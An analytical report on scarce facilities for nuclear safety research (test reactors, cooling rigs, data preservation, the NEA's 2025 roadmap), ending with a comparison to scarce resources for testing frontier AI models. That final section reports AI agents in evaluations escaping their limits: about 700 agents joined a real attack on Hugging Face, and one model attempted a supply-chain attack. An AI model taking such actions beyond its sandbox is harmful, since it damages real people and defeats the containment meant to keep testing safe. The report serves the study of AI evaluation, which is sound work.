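Halden had more international support than any other facility. Other countries had helped pay for its experiments for sixty years, but they could not make Norway keep the reactor open. Norway has no nuclear power plants, so it was maintaining an old reactor largely for the benefit of countries that have them.

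Age was a problem almost everywhere. In 2007 every relevant test reactor in Europe was between 40 and 50 years old, and those in Japan, the United States and Canada were about as old. The main exception was Korea's HANARO, which had been running for about ten years. Refurbishing a reactor is worth the cost only if it then runs for many years, so a four-year joint project is a poor way to finance the work.

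JMTR never restarted after a government-funded refurbishment. *Decommissioning plan of JMTR* (2025) reports that the operator shut the reactor down in August 2006, in what was meant to be a temporary shutdown, and refurbished it between the financial years 2007 and 2010. The reactor was already out of service when the 2007 review recommended monitoring it. After the earthquake of March 2011 and the new safety rules of December 2013, a technical panel with outside specialists concluded in August 2016 that JMTR needed another large-scale refurbishment to withstand earthquakes. The operator now plans to dismantle it.

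The experts had left the future of PHEBUS to France, which closed it. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, reported in 2024 that the decree for dismantling PHEBUS had been issued since the end of 2023. It added that the designers of such reactors, working from the 1960s to the 1980s, had not considered dismantling. The owner of an old test reactor therefore faces an uncertain dismantling cost, which foreign partners who want a few years of data have no reason to share.

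### FIDES and the replacement reactors

The NEA responded to these closures with the FIDES network of test reactors. If one reactor closes, members can continue experiments at the others and may be able to move some of the lost work there. The network also lets a country without its own test reactor take part in a range of experiments through one agreement. By October 2025, members had irradiated cladding materials and tested how fuel responds to sudden bursts of power, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA meeting focuses on irradiation experiments* (2025).

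The current phase, FIDES-II, began only in October 2022 and has not yet had to deal with an expensive refurbishment. It is therefore too early to cite it as evidence that a network is easier to sustain than separate projects, as Adorni and colleagues do. The network makes better use of the remaining reactors, but it still relies on some, such as BR-2 in Belgium and LVR-15 in the Czech Republic, that belong to the same ageing European group that worried the experts in 2007.

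In 2021 the experts hoped that new and restarted reactors would fill some of the gap. The American reactor TREAT, which produces short bursts of power, had already restarted. They expected France's Jules Horowitz Reactor to start by the mid-2020s and Belgium's MYRRHA in the mid-2030s, and thought the United States could finish its Versatile Test Reactor by 2026. Test reactors can take much longer to build than planned. Even if the French reactor had started on time, researchers would have waited about seven years for it after Halden closed.

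The new reactors would not have been straightforward replacements for Halden either. The Versatile Test Reactor was meant to supply fast neutrons for developing advanced reactors, whereas Halden mainly served countries with water-cooled reactors. In its 2024 summary, the NEA still described the capacity for irradiation experiments as lost.

### Facilities that politics put out of reach

The NEA's projects can no longer use MIR, a Russian reactor for testing fuel, or PSB-VVER, a large model of the cooling system in a Russian-designed reactor. The NEA reported the loss of access in 2024, but the facilities have not necessarily closed. The likely cause of the loss is Russia's suspension from the agency in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine.

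The expert groups defined risk as the chance that a facility would shut down, so their method did not cover this kind of loss. They had also encouraged co-operation with Russia. In 2021 the experts still named MIR among the reactors that could replace some of Halden's work, and MIR's operator was planning an experiment under FIDES.

The loss matters most to the countries that run Russian-designed reactors, which include the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia. Finland's PACTEL, the other cooling rig for these reactors on the monitoring list, is still available, but the current NEA project uses its PWR-PACTEL configuration, which is based on the EPR, a western European design. It is unclear how easily its operators could return to tests for Russian-designed reactors. If the list had recorded the political conditions for access to each facility, readers could at least have seen how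 much depended on one country.

### A case for spare facilities

By 2026 some of the people closest to the joint projects had concluded that the system needed to change. Adorni and colleagues write that the current "model of stand-alone joint projects is no longer sustainable", because closures and the loss of experts have left gaps that no single country can fill. Several of them work for the NEA or for organisations that run test facilities, so they have an interest in a larger programme. But their judgement is more credible because they are criticising an arrangement that their own organisations have used for decades.

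A proposed framework called ATHENA, modelled partly on FIDES, would support research on cooling and containment. Members would agree on priorities together and start two or three projects a year, instead of waiting for each operator to make its own proposal. This would spread spending more evenly and let operators know further in advance which experiments other countries want, so that they could plan staff and equipment. The starting budget would be the EUR 6.25 million a year that members already spend, and its sponsors hope to attract more contributors, including companies and countries outside the NEA.

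The plan also departs from the 2007 minimum of one cooling rig per reactor type. ATHENA's planners want facilities with overlapping capabilities, so that researchers have an alternative when one is unavailable and can compare results at different scales. PKL's closure supports this approach, because researchers could still run large tests for that reactor type at LSTF and ATLAS, whereas there was no second rig for RD-14M's reactor type.

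The plan does not specify who will pay for spare facilities. Its sponsors intend to work out funding, governance and selection criteria in 2026 and 2027. Each facility's owner and national government will remain responsible for keeping it open.

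## Preserving data and expertise when a facility closes

When a facility closes, experiments there end, and the records of earlier experiments and the team that knows how to run the equipment and interpret its results may also be lost. However, data or expertise can survive a closure. PKL no longer runs tests, but its owner has offered data from 15 earlier experiments to a current joint project. Argonne National Laboratory replaced its old rig for research on molten cores, but drew on some of the same expertise for the new one.

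As early as 1995, the CSNI was worried that countries were decommissioning facilities and disbanding experienced teams, and it expected a "critical loss of competence", according to the foreword of the NEA's *Nuclear safety research in OECD countries. Capabilities and facilities* (1997). Data received less attention. The earlier expert groups recognised that experimental databases needed upkeep, but the 2021 group was the first to make general recommendations about them.

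### Why a published report is not enough

For some older experiments, project reports are the only available record. Engineers can learn the experimenters' conclusions from these reports. But the NEA's *Preservation of Key Experimental Datasets for Nuclear Safety* (2026) explains that testing a new code means recreating the experiment in the code, which takes much more information.

The engineer needs the rig's geometry, its starting state and the boundary conditions, meaning those the operators imposed during the test, such as heating power and coolant flow. If the coolant flow is missing, the engineer has to assume a value, and any mismatch between the code's results and the measurements may come from that assumption instead of the code.

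Measurement uncertainty also matters. A code that calculates a cladding temperature of 850 degrees when the experimenters reported 800 is wrong if the measurement was accurate to within 5 degrees, but may be right if it was accurate only to within 60. Many older datasets do not state this uncertainty.

Radiation makes this harder inside a reactor because it changes the instruments. A thermocouple produces a small voltage, which experimenters convert to a temperature. Neutrons gradually turn some of the atoms in its wires into other elements, so the same voltage corresponds to a different temperature. Pressure sensors also drift as their metal bellows slowly deform. Researchers who have the raw voltages can recalculate the temperatures when someone improves the correction for drift, but they usually cannot do this from a printed temperature curve.

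NuScale attributed an early mismatch between code predictions and test data to a small detail, missing powder in its heater rods. The company could investigate because it had the rig and the people who ran it. An analyst with only a published report thirty years later might well have blamed the code.

Some of this information is never written down. At an NEA workshop in November 2021, specialists reported that facility descriptions were often incomplete because staff had retired, and that experimenters often gave important clarifications only orally, at project meetings. Commercial secrecy causes other gaps, even in current projects. Many fuel rods spend years in a power reactor before a test, and companies may not disclose how they made the fuel or exactly how the reactor operated.

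Using the data is the most reliable way to find such gaps. In a benchmark, several teams simulate the same experiment with their own codes and compare the results with the measurements. They soon notice if a dimension or a flow rate is missing, and the experimenters can supply it if they are still available. The NEA's experts therefore want every joint project to include a benchmark and to budget for it.

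They regard the agency's handbook of criticality experiments as a model. These experiments test whether a given arrangement of nuclear material can sustain a chain reaction. The handbook has about 80,000 pages and covers 5,121 critical or near-critical arrangements. Someone, ideally from the original facility, evaluates each experiment. An independent colleague then checks the evaluation, and a different institution reviews it. The editors also kept more than 800 other arrangements that did not meet the required quality, and labelled them as such.

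The approach used for criticality experiments will be hard to copy in other fields, because these experiments have unusually simple results and well-defined layouts. For cooling research, the NEA Data Bank, the agency's archive of data and computer programs, holds validated data from about 69 integral experiments and 30 major tests of single phenomena. Severe-accident research has no comprehensive collection. Many of its datasets are still with the institutions that produced them, and some of those institutions' databases have become obsolete or inaccessible.

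### Saving Halden's records

The closure of the Halden reactor in June 2018 made the problem urgent, because its records went back to 1958. IFE, the Norwegian institute that ran the reactor, reports in *Successful HRP workshop at OECD NEA in Paris* that members of the Halden Reactor Project ranked the proposals for its remaining work that autumn and put safeguarding the data first. The preliminary budget for the data was 20 million Norwegian kroner (about EUR 2 million), which would have paid for less than two months of research at the project's 2009–2011 rate of spending.

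IFE had kept the measurements in a custom-built system, with reports and technical drawings in separate archives. In 2021 it brought them together in a "Data Lake", a searchable store for many kinds of file. The NEA reports that the Data Lake lasted only until the end of 2023, mainly because of maintenance costs, licence fees and dependence on particular software. IFE replaced it with a simpler database and an open-source search tool, and gave each member a copy on a hard drive. The NEA has kept the master copy since early 2024.

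The Halden collection includes reports, presentations, images and long series of measurements, according to the NEA's *Halden Reactor Project Legacy Database*. Organisations in NEA countries can ask for access, even if they never paid for the experiments. The NEA's *Integral Experiments Data, Databases, Benchmarks and Safety Joint Projects* lists the package as "tested restricted" on 3 December 2024.

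It is less clear whether the records are complete enough to validate new codes. A CSNI working group finished a benchmark on this question in June 2025, but the NEA did not include the result in its 2026 report.

Halden's research has also continued since its reactor shut down. Specialists are still examining and heating samples of its fuel in hot cells at Studsvik, Sweden, after transport delays. The NEA's *Halden Reactor Project* gives the budget for 2024–2026 as about EUR 3.9 million, less than a tenth of the figure for 2009–2011. The project is due to close at the end of 2026 with a new version of the database.

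### The 2021 recommendations

The experts wrote the NEA's 2021 report while this rescue was under way. They said Halden's closure had highlighted the need to preserve key experiments in international databases, and they made four recommendations. The left column below draws on that report, and the right column draws on the NEA's 2024 and 2026 reports.

| Recommendation | Progress |
|---|---|
| Each joint project should have a plan for preserving data and send the NEA a copy of its primary data | Most projects send data after their confidentiality period, but there are significant gaps |
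| CSNI working groups should identify the key datasets in their fields | A task group described important datasets in six fields; working groups still need to report which are in danger |
| A task group from several NEA committees should consider how to preserve key datasets | The CSNI set up the group in December 2020 and approved its report in June 2024; the NEA published it in 2026 |
| Working groups should choose a way to preserve each key dataset and start the work | Halden has a database; groups are developing standards for cooling experiments and for fuel tests with sudden bursts of power |

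The recommendation to send data to the NEA partly repeated existing mandates, which required joint projects to transfer their data when they ended but had not prevented the gaps. The task group concluded that projects should settle ownership, access and the contents of the data package at the start. Its workshop had also favoured collecting data throughout a project, because a single "data dump" at the end is risky. These changes are sensible because by the end of a project the money has run out and the staff are looking for other work.

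Identifying the key datasets has gone less well. The task group asked in a questionnaire which datasets were vulnerable, and 20 people or organisations replied. Its report describes many collections but does not rank them by importance or risk of loss, so it gives a working group with money for one rescue little help in choosing what to save. A reasonable rule would be to start with closed facilities whose staff have not yet retired. Nobody can repeat the experiments done there, and the people who could fill gaps in the records will not be available for much longer.

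A CSNI working group has started an activity called THEMPo to define a standard record for cooling experiments. The record would include the rig's geometry, the initial and boundary conditions, and the measurements with their uncertainties. Building a database of these records would take much more money and expert time, and the NEA's 2024 summary includes a suggestion to fund it through a joint project.

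Databases also need continued funding. Two NEA projects on the ageing of electrical cables produced databases and then ended for lack of sustained international support. Halden's Data Lake lasted about three years. The task group therefore recommended durable formats, such as plain text files and PDFs, and open-source search tools. These make an archive less likely to become unreadable, but someone still has to maintain it and answer users' questions.

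### How experiments train people

People cannot learn to run a test rig from records alone, even complete ones. An experimental team has to install instruments, notice when one is faulty, predict the result of a test and explain why the prediction was wrong. People learn much of this by doing the work and seldom write it down. This is the main argument for training staff on real experiments, and it is also why closing a facility can damage a country's ability to interpret old data.

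Supporters of joint projects also say that experiments attract recruits. At the 2023 review of the projects, Katharina Stummeyer of GRS, a German safety research organisation, said that research at this level could draw young people into a sector that struggles to recruit them. Toyoshi Fuketa of Japan's nuclear regulator said that people whom member countries had sent to work at Halden had become technical experts. Both claims are plausible, but they are testimony from people in the field, and the NEA's summary does not compare Halden's trainees with people who learned from simulations or old data.

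The NEA's NEST training programme places students and young professionals with host organisations for one to twelve months. *Developing the Workforce of Tomorrow*, by NEA Director-General William Magwood (2026), reports more than 235 placements since 2019, or about 34 a year, across 15 countries. Some were in fields such as robotics and medicine, and one completed project used PANDA. The programme can introduce people to large experiments, but a few months at a rig cannot replace the experience of someone who has run it for twenty years.

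### Retirement

Little precise evidence exists on how many experimental specialists are about to retire. SNETP's *Nuclear research landscape in the EU* (2023) cites a 2022 report by the French presidency of the EU Council, which found that half of the EU workforce that builds and operates nuclear facilities will soon reach retirement age. That figure does not cover researchers specifically. SNETP outlined a study to count research staff and estimate how many will be needed over the next decade, which suggests that reliable numbers did not exist.

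Ki-Yong Choi of the Korean institute that operates ATLAS called data preservation very urgent in 2023 because many experts were retiring. The missing facility descriptions reported at the 2021 workshop are stronger evidence that retirements and other departures threaten the data, because in that case departures had already damaged the records. The NEA says that young researchers' interest fell after the Fukushima accident but seems to be recovering as new reactor designs appear. Recruitment may therefore be improving, but new recruits can learn from older colleagues only if they arrive before those colleagues leave.

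Some expertise can survive a closure when the specialists have somewhere else to do the work, as happened with Halden. Its research on how people work in control rooms became a separate project in 2021 and continues, according to IFE's *65 years of Research on Nuclear Safety*. UJV, a Czech nuclear research company that helped prepare the Halden database, reports that some of the fuel and materials experiments moved to other reactors, including LVR-15 in the Czech Republic.

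### Does standby preserve a capability?

A country that cannot pay for experiments may put a facility on standby, stopping tests but leaving the equipment in place. This is cheaper than running the facility and allows for a possible restart. But testing requires expertise as well as equipment, and a team with no experiments to run will usually disperse.

The NEA's reviews contain only a few relevant cases. The French rig KROTOS spent time on standby before researchers used it for the SERENA project, and the American test reactor TREAT also restarted successfully. These cases show that equipment can return to use after a pause. They are weak evidence that standby preserved the capability, because the NEA does not record what happened to either team in the meantime, how many of the original staff came back, or how long the operators needed to get reliable results.

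An idle facility can also become unusable without being neglected, as JMTR in Japan did when the safety rules changed during its shutdown.

Restarting a facility also takes time. PANDA's team was already in place and still needed years to prepare for SETH. A team that first had to recruit staff and relearn how to run the rig would probably need longer, so a rig on standby is of little use to a regulator with an urgent question.

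Standby is more credible if the staff stay together on a similar rig and return to run occasional tests. Analysts can also keep some skills by working on old data. According to the NEA's summary, the 2001 group's idea of a centre of excellence included "virtual" centres, whose members are usually in different places and communicate electronically. A virtual centre working on old data might help preserve the ability to interpret experiments, but its members would get no practice in running them.

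For idle rigs such as TROI in Korea and NuScale's in Oregon, the CSNI would learn more from the date of the last successful test and the number of experienced operators still on site than from a note that the equipment exists.

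## Safety questions that no existing facility can answer

The expert groups spent most of their effort on facilities that might close. A separate problem is a gap, which is a safety question that needs an experiment no available facility can perform. A question does not count as a gap if engineers can settle it by calculation or make it harmless with a larger safety margin. A facility must also be accessible to fill a gap. Russia's MIR reactor, for example, can test fuel, but NEA projects can no longer use it.

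The owner and staff of a facility at risk have a reason to warn the CSNI before its funding deadline, but no one has the same stake in a rig that was never built. Some gaps in testing capability open when a facility closes. The closure of RD-14M, for example, left NEA countries without a large rig for testing cooling in heavy-water reactors. Other gaps appear when designers propose a reactor unlike any that existing rigs simulate.

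### How a method built on facilities can miss a gap

The 2007 group began with safety issues but scored the facilities, so an issue that no facility could study did not add to any score, however urgent it was. The experts had to report such issues separately.

The choice of issues also favoured existing reactors. According to the NEA's 2021 report, the experts looked first for facilities relevant to the generation of reactors now running, and also gave credit for potential usefulness to newer designs. Joint projects reinforce this because they usually start with a proposal from a test facility's operator, who will propose questions about steam and water if the facility is a steam-and-water rig.

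A listed facility can also be inadequate, so counting facilities does not reveal every gap. The NEA's 2007 report notes that many cooling rigs had too few instruments to check codes that calculate flow in fine detail, but the experts included them for completeness. Older experiments had given traditional codes a sound basis but had not produced enough data for multi-dimensional ones.

Starting with existing facilities is reasonable because many proposed reactors are never built, and a test facility for a cancelled design is wasted money. The 2007 group excluded designs more than ten years from deployment partly because they were still preliminary. But a large facility takes years to plan and build, so a review that waits until a design is nearly ready will identify the gap too late to fill it before licensing.

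### The four issues of 2007

The 2007 experts named four issues for which they had found no large-scale facility.

- **Clogged strainers.** After a pipe break, pumps collect the spilled water from the bottom of the containment and send it back to the core. Strainers keep debris out of the pumps, but too much debris can cut off the flow. Chemical reactions in the water can make matters worse by producing a gelatinous material.
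- **Three-dimensional flow in the core.** Plant owners want more power from the same volume of core. In cores where water can move sideways between fuel assemblies, this cross-flow may be all that prevents a layer of steam from insulating the hottest rod. Researchers needed measurements of steam and temperature throughout a core to develop models of it.
- **Long-term behaviour of concrete.** Concrete structures have to remain sound for as long as the plant operates, and it is hard to reproduce decades of service in a laboratory.
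- **Flow-induced vibration.** Moving coolant can shake pipes and internal parts until they wear or crack.

The scoring method left out issues that no existing facility was well suited to study, such as strainers. The experts considered strainers highly relevant to safety and rated knowledge of them "medium". A facility well suited to studying them would have earned 0.6 points, as many as PANDA earned for passive safety systems.

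The experts asked the CSNI's working groups to decide whether the four issues required large-scale facilities at all. This was sensible, because a small test can be enough to study a strainer, and samples from old plants can reveal a good deal about concrete. The four issues were therefore possible gaps, and the 2007 report sets no deadline for deciding which were real.

### Gas, sodium and molten salt

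Among reactors not cooled by water, the 2007 experts listed research needs only for the high-temperature gas-cooled type. These included measurements of oxidation if air enters the reactor, and irradiation tests to measure how much radioactive material the fuel releases as it heats up. They addressed this advice to designers and regulators and made no recommendations to the CSNI.

The NEA's Task Group on Advanced Reactor Experimental Facilities (TAREF) went further by ranking both issues and facilities for gas-cooled reactors and sodium fast reactors. A sodium fast reactor is cooled by liquid sodium and sustains the chain reaction with fast neutrons, whereas an ordinary power reactor uses water to slow its neutrons. The 2021 review reproduces TAREF's summary ratings for gas-cooled reactors and its highest-ranked issues and facilities for sodium reactors. Ranking both issues and facilities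 makes it easier to find high-ranking issues that have no suitable facility.

The 2021 experts relied on TAREF's evaluations for these two types and added general safety issues for molten salt and small modular reactors. In some molten salt designs the fuel is dissolved in the coolant, so decades of experiments on solid fuel rods are of limited use. The 2021 report covers molten salt reactors in about three pages and small modular reactors in less than one. As in 2007, the experts offered this material to designers, operators and researchers for their own planning.

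Another NEA group, which built the facilities database, had tried to forecast more broadly what future research would require. Its 2009 report covers subjects as distant as reactors driven by particle accelerators and hydrogen production with nuclear heat.

The phenomena identification and ranking table is an existing, more systematic method. Specialists choose a reactor and an accident, list the physical processes involved, and rate each by its importance and how well they understand it. Important processes that they understand poorly need research, whether or not a facility exists to study them. According to the NEA's 2024 summary, participants in the 2023 review of joint projects recommended such tables for innovative reactors and ageing plants.

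### The 2025 roadmap

The participants in that review had also asked for a research roadmap, and the CSNI approved the work in July 2023. The NEA published its *Strategic Roadmap for Nuclear Reactor Safety Research* in 2025. A Chinese edition, *核反应堆安全研究战略路线图* (2025), lists 11 main authors. Six work for the American, French and Japanese nuclear regulators. The others include Uwe Stoll of Framatome, the company that closed PKL, and Ki-Yong Choi, whose Korean institute operates ATLAS.

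Regulators need test results but have less reason than an operator to favour a particular rig, so this group was better balanced than one drawn mainly from laboratories. However, no member came from a company developing a molten salt or sodium reactor. The roadmap is presented as a high-level consensus, but its stated conclusions are the authors' personal views, so no government has committed to any of them.

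The roadmap covers reactor safety and leaves out waste, decommissioning and fuel-cycle plants. It has six subject areas:

- **Fuel and cladding.** Fuel that stays in reactors for longer or has higher enrichment comes first, along with new claddings, because companies expect to use them within a few years.
- **Advanced materials.** Metals and graphite must survive temperatures of up to 800 degrees Celsius, intense radiation and corrosive coolants.
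- **Cooling.** Many new designs rely on natural circulation, which the small pressure differences that drive it make sensitive to disturbances such as trapped gas.
- **Severe accidents.** One of the two top priorities is to show that new designs practically eliminate accidents with large radioactive releases. The other is to check that accident measures at existing plants will still work after 60 years or more.
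- **Long and flexible operation.** About 68 per cent of the world's operating reactors are more than 30 years old, and many owners want to run them well beyond their original lifetimes.
- **Cross-cutting subjects.** These range from fire and earthquakes to digital controls, artificial intelligence and 3D-printed parts.

Priorities are set within these areas, but the areas are not ranked against one another. Governments are advised to weigh national interests, the urgency of a question, the maturity of the technology, and the availability of money, skills and infrastructure. The last criterion could work against filling gaps, because a question might rank lower for lack of the very facility it needs. Governments would do better to rank the questions first and consider the facilities afterwards.

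### What is missing

Recent closures caused part of the shortage. The NEA reports that cooling research lacks some key capabilities, particularly since PKL closed. It also counts the French reactor OSIRIS among the lost test reactors.

Other experiments were never widely available. The table gives the main shortages that the roadmap identifies for new types of reactor.

| Subject | What researchers lack |
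|---|---|
| Fuel and materials for fast reactors | A fast-neutron test reactor in an NEA country |
| TRISO fuel, made of tiny uranium particles in protective layers | Facilities that can expose full-size fuel to rapid changes in power; very few exist |
| Molten salt fuel | A dedicated facility for tests of the same kind |
| Structural materials | Facilities that combine high temperature, radiation and a corrosive coolant |
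| Cooling with gas, liquid metal or salt | Enough large test rigs |

The history of Hastelloy N, a nickel alloy designed to resist molten salt, shows why tests need to combine conditions. In an early molten salt reactor experiment, tellurium produced by fission caused the alloy to crack. A corrosion test in clean salt would not have revealed this, because clean salt contains no fission products. Operators can reduce the cracking by controlling the salt's chemistry, but it is unclear whether other candidate alloys are vulnerable, or how radiation and corrosion act together. Most experiments on high-temperature materials still vary one condition at a time.

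Three of the four issues from 2007 also reappear in some form in the roadmap: three-dimensional effects in the core during a loss-of-coolant accident, structural damage from interaction with moving fluid, and the slow degradation of concrete by radiation and chemical reactions. Some work may have been done on them in the intervening 18 years, but their return suggests that passing them to working groups was not enough to resolve them.

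Researchers can answer some of these questions without a new facility. Owners of commercial reactors can load a few experimental fuel rods among the ordinary ones, although this tests the fuel only under normal operation. Faster methods of qualifying fuel rely on small-scale tests and calculation, but regulators will want experimental proof before they accept them. For concrete and other ageing materials, the best source may be retired power plants, which contain materials that have been in service for decades. The NEA recommends an international programme to collect samples from them. This may be the most urgent of the roadmap's proposals, because the samples are lost once a plant is demolished.

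### Co-ordination and money

The roadmap's main proposal is for the NEA to lead new frameworks for shared research, modelled partly on the FIDES network of test reactors. One framework would cover cooling and another severe accidents, and each would combine experiments with code validation, training and data preservation. The NEA would also convene specialists in advanced materials to identify gaps, specify the experimental capabilities needed and draw up a long-term plan. They would start from the missing experiments, whereas the earlier expert groups had to review existing facilities.

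Funding is harder to arrange than co-ordination, and the paper describes it as an unresolved problem. It proposes that governments pay for shared facilities, independent checks of designers' safety claims, and early research on reactors that are still concepts. Companies would pay more when the research directly supports their products. According to the NEA, designers of new reactors currently concentrate on proving that their concepts work and often do not invest in the wider safety research.

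This division is fair in principle but difficult to apply. A test of molten salt fuel would serve the company selling the reactor, the regulator reviewing it and perhaps some competitors. The company will want to protect its design, but other researchers may test the wrong thing without the details. If the two sides cannot agree on terms, the NEA wants regulators to identify the capabilities that public money must provide. The roadmap contains no budget and leaves a detailed funding plan to later work.

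The 2026 proposal for the ATHENA framework is the clearest follow-up so far, but it covers only cooling and containment. Planning for research on severe accidents had begun earlier. According to the NEA's *Summary Report of the FRAME Workshop in Operating and Future Reactors* (2025), the NEA and American partners, including the electricity industry's research institute, held a workshop on future research in September 2024, as several projects begun after Fukushima were nearing completion. Operators have a better chance of keeping their teams together if the next research questions are discussed before current projects end.

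The International Atomic Energy Agency has a separate four-year project on how to design fuel and material tests in research reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA project focuses on research reactor testing of fuels and materials* (2026). The project will produce technical guidance, which may help researchers get more from existing reactors but will not give them a fast-neutron reactor.

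### Preserve an old facility or build a new one?

Preserving a working rig keeps together a team that knows its faults and lets researchers compare new results with decades of earlier ones. Closing it saves money immediately, but any promised replacement depends on a future government, and the 2007 experts did not expect such a promise to be kept.

At 2007 costs, replacing the PANDA rig for $10 million, the bottom of the experts' range, would cost as much as running it for five to ten years at $1 million to $2 million a year. By this rough comparison, an owner who expected nobody to need PANDA for 15 years could save money by closing it and building another later.

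At the 2007 rate, running the rig from 2001 to 2026 would have cost $25 million to $50 million, several times the $10 million minimum price of a replacement. That comparison is too favourable to closure, because the $10 million excludes the cost of training a new team and the running costs also supported a long series of experiments. Whether preservation was worth the money depends on whether those experiments were worth doing or served mainly to keep the rig busy.

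Building a new facility is better when no modification would make an old one suitable. A rig designed for steam and water cannot simply be refilled with molten salt at several hundred degrees. A new facility can also have the dense instrumentation that modern codes require. An old facility may also never return to service even after refurbishment, as happened with Japan's JMTR reactor.

Argonne's ROSAU project shows that new construction can be affordable. Its proposed budget averages about $900,000 for each of the 11 experiments on the new rig. The project also supports the case for preservation, because Argonne could draw on parts and expertise from its old rig. However, its budget is a poor guide to the cost of a test reactor.

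The two options compete for the same money. ATHENA's proposed starting budget would only match current spending, and a full year of it would not pay for one new rig in PANDA's class. The roadmap recommends maintaining old facilities, modernising them and building new ones, but does not specify which to prioritise if governments cannot afford all three.

For water-cooled reactors, preservation should usually come first, because hundreds of them will operate for decades and the existing rigs suit them. For other coolants there is often little to preserve, so someone has to build the first rig and agree who may use it afterwards. Developers of small water-cooled reactors usually build a scaled test rig while they apply for a licence, and NuScale's rig in Oregon may now become available for shared research. Governments that subsidise test rigs for molten salt or sodium reactors could require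 shared access in the original contract, while the developer still needs their money.

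## Which resources for testing AI are scarce

People who test AI models also depend on resources that others control, although few of these resemble a large rig such as PANDA. To test whether a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models available at a given time) could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network, an evaluator needs access to the model, computing power, a test environment the model cannot escape, questions it has not seen before, and specialists in the relevant fields. More money would quickly ease some of these shortages but would do little for others.

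Much of the recent evidence comes from two government bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

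### Access to the model

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers the model learned in training) private and lets outsiders send requests to the model. Anyone can test a released product this way, but filters usually block dangerous requests, so the results may reflect the filters more than the model's abilities.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has deeper access. It says companies let it test models before release and tell it about their development methods. As a trusted partner, it can also have the developers' filters switched off during a test, as it did in a 2026 study of hacking ability.

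This access is voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, can refuse a licence until the applicant supplies the evidence.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. It wanted to ensure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic then restricted access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The administration reversed its decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of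 AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

That is a short time compared with the years a nuclear rig may stand idle, but it can be long enough to miss the chance to test a model before release. AISI had no substitute for the missing models, and more funding would not have helped. The episode resembles the NEA's loss of access to Russia's MIR reactor. It was also part of a wider change. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

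Most other evaluators have less access than AISI, which was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of an earlier Mythos model, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. AISI is a government body that publishes its own findings, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes too far when it argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors that the companies choose. But a company that chooses its assessor can choose a different one next time, which gives the assessor a reason to please the company.

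Evaluators have easy access to open-weight models because the developers publish the weights. They can run these models on their own machines and remove the filters without asking permission. But open models trail the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An institute that could test only open models would therefore learn about new dangers several months late.

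### Compute and the cost of a test

Compute is the processing power that a model uses to produce its answers. When an evaluator tests a closed model through the developer's interface, the model runs on the developer's chips, and the evaluator usually pays for their use or receives credits. To test an open model, the evaluator has to find chips to run it on.

The cost of running a test depends on four numbers:

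Cost = tasks × attempts per task × compute per attempt × price of compute

A written test needs little compute. The chemistry test that FedScoop describes has 600 questions, and its makers gave it to roughly 30 models, which makes about 18,000 answers if each model answered every question once. Testing an agent, a model that acts through software tools, needs far more. An agent trying to break into a simulated company network has to plan, run commands, read the results and try again, so one attempt can take many hours and use as much compute as thousands of short answers.

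Evaluators usually limit the compute an agent may use. AISI found that raising this limit changed the agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress. A test with a low compute limit can therefore make a dangerous model look safe. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that readers should always interpret an estimate of cyber risk alongside the test's budget.

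Falling prices offset some of this. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a test that cost £1,000 would cost about £77 a year later if the evaluator only wanted the same performance. But much of a fall like this comes from switching to newer, more efficient models, and an evaluator cannot replace the model it is testing with a cheaper one.

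If an institute also allows ten times as much compute per attempt and makes ten times as many attempts, so that it can detect rare successes, the test needs 100 times the compute. Even with the full 13-fold fall in price, the test would cost almost eight times as much. Whether testing gets cheaper depends on how quickly evaluators raise their limits. They have a good reason to raise them, because the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish alone has been doubling every few months by AISI's measure.

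Better methods can save some of the money. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which stops running a test once the estimate is precise enough. It helps most when a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, and less at the success rates in between, which matter most for judging whether a model has just become dangerous.

Compute is probably not AISI's tightest constraint, because the institute has priority access to a British public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Independent evaluators without such access have to pay commercial prices, apply for public compute alongside other researchers, or accept credits from the companies they test. Credits save money but give the company some influence over how thorough the test can be.

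### A test environment that holds

AI agents can do real harm during a test, so containment is one of the resources that testing requires. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models.

Evaluators normally run agents in a sandbox, a computer system whose programs should not be able to reach anything outside it. For hacking tests, they add a cyber range, a simulated network with targets to attack. Anyone with suitable machines can set up a basic sandbox, and AISI gives away a toolkit for it, but a sandbox that reliably contains the strongest models is much harder to obtain.

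In the 2026 study, AISI staff compared an old cyber range with a new one. They tested seven models in 122 runs, or about nine runs per model on each range if divided evenly. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but staff gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. They had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. Some agents then took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

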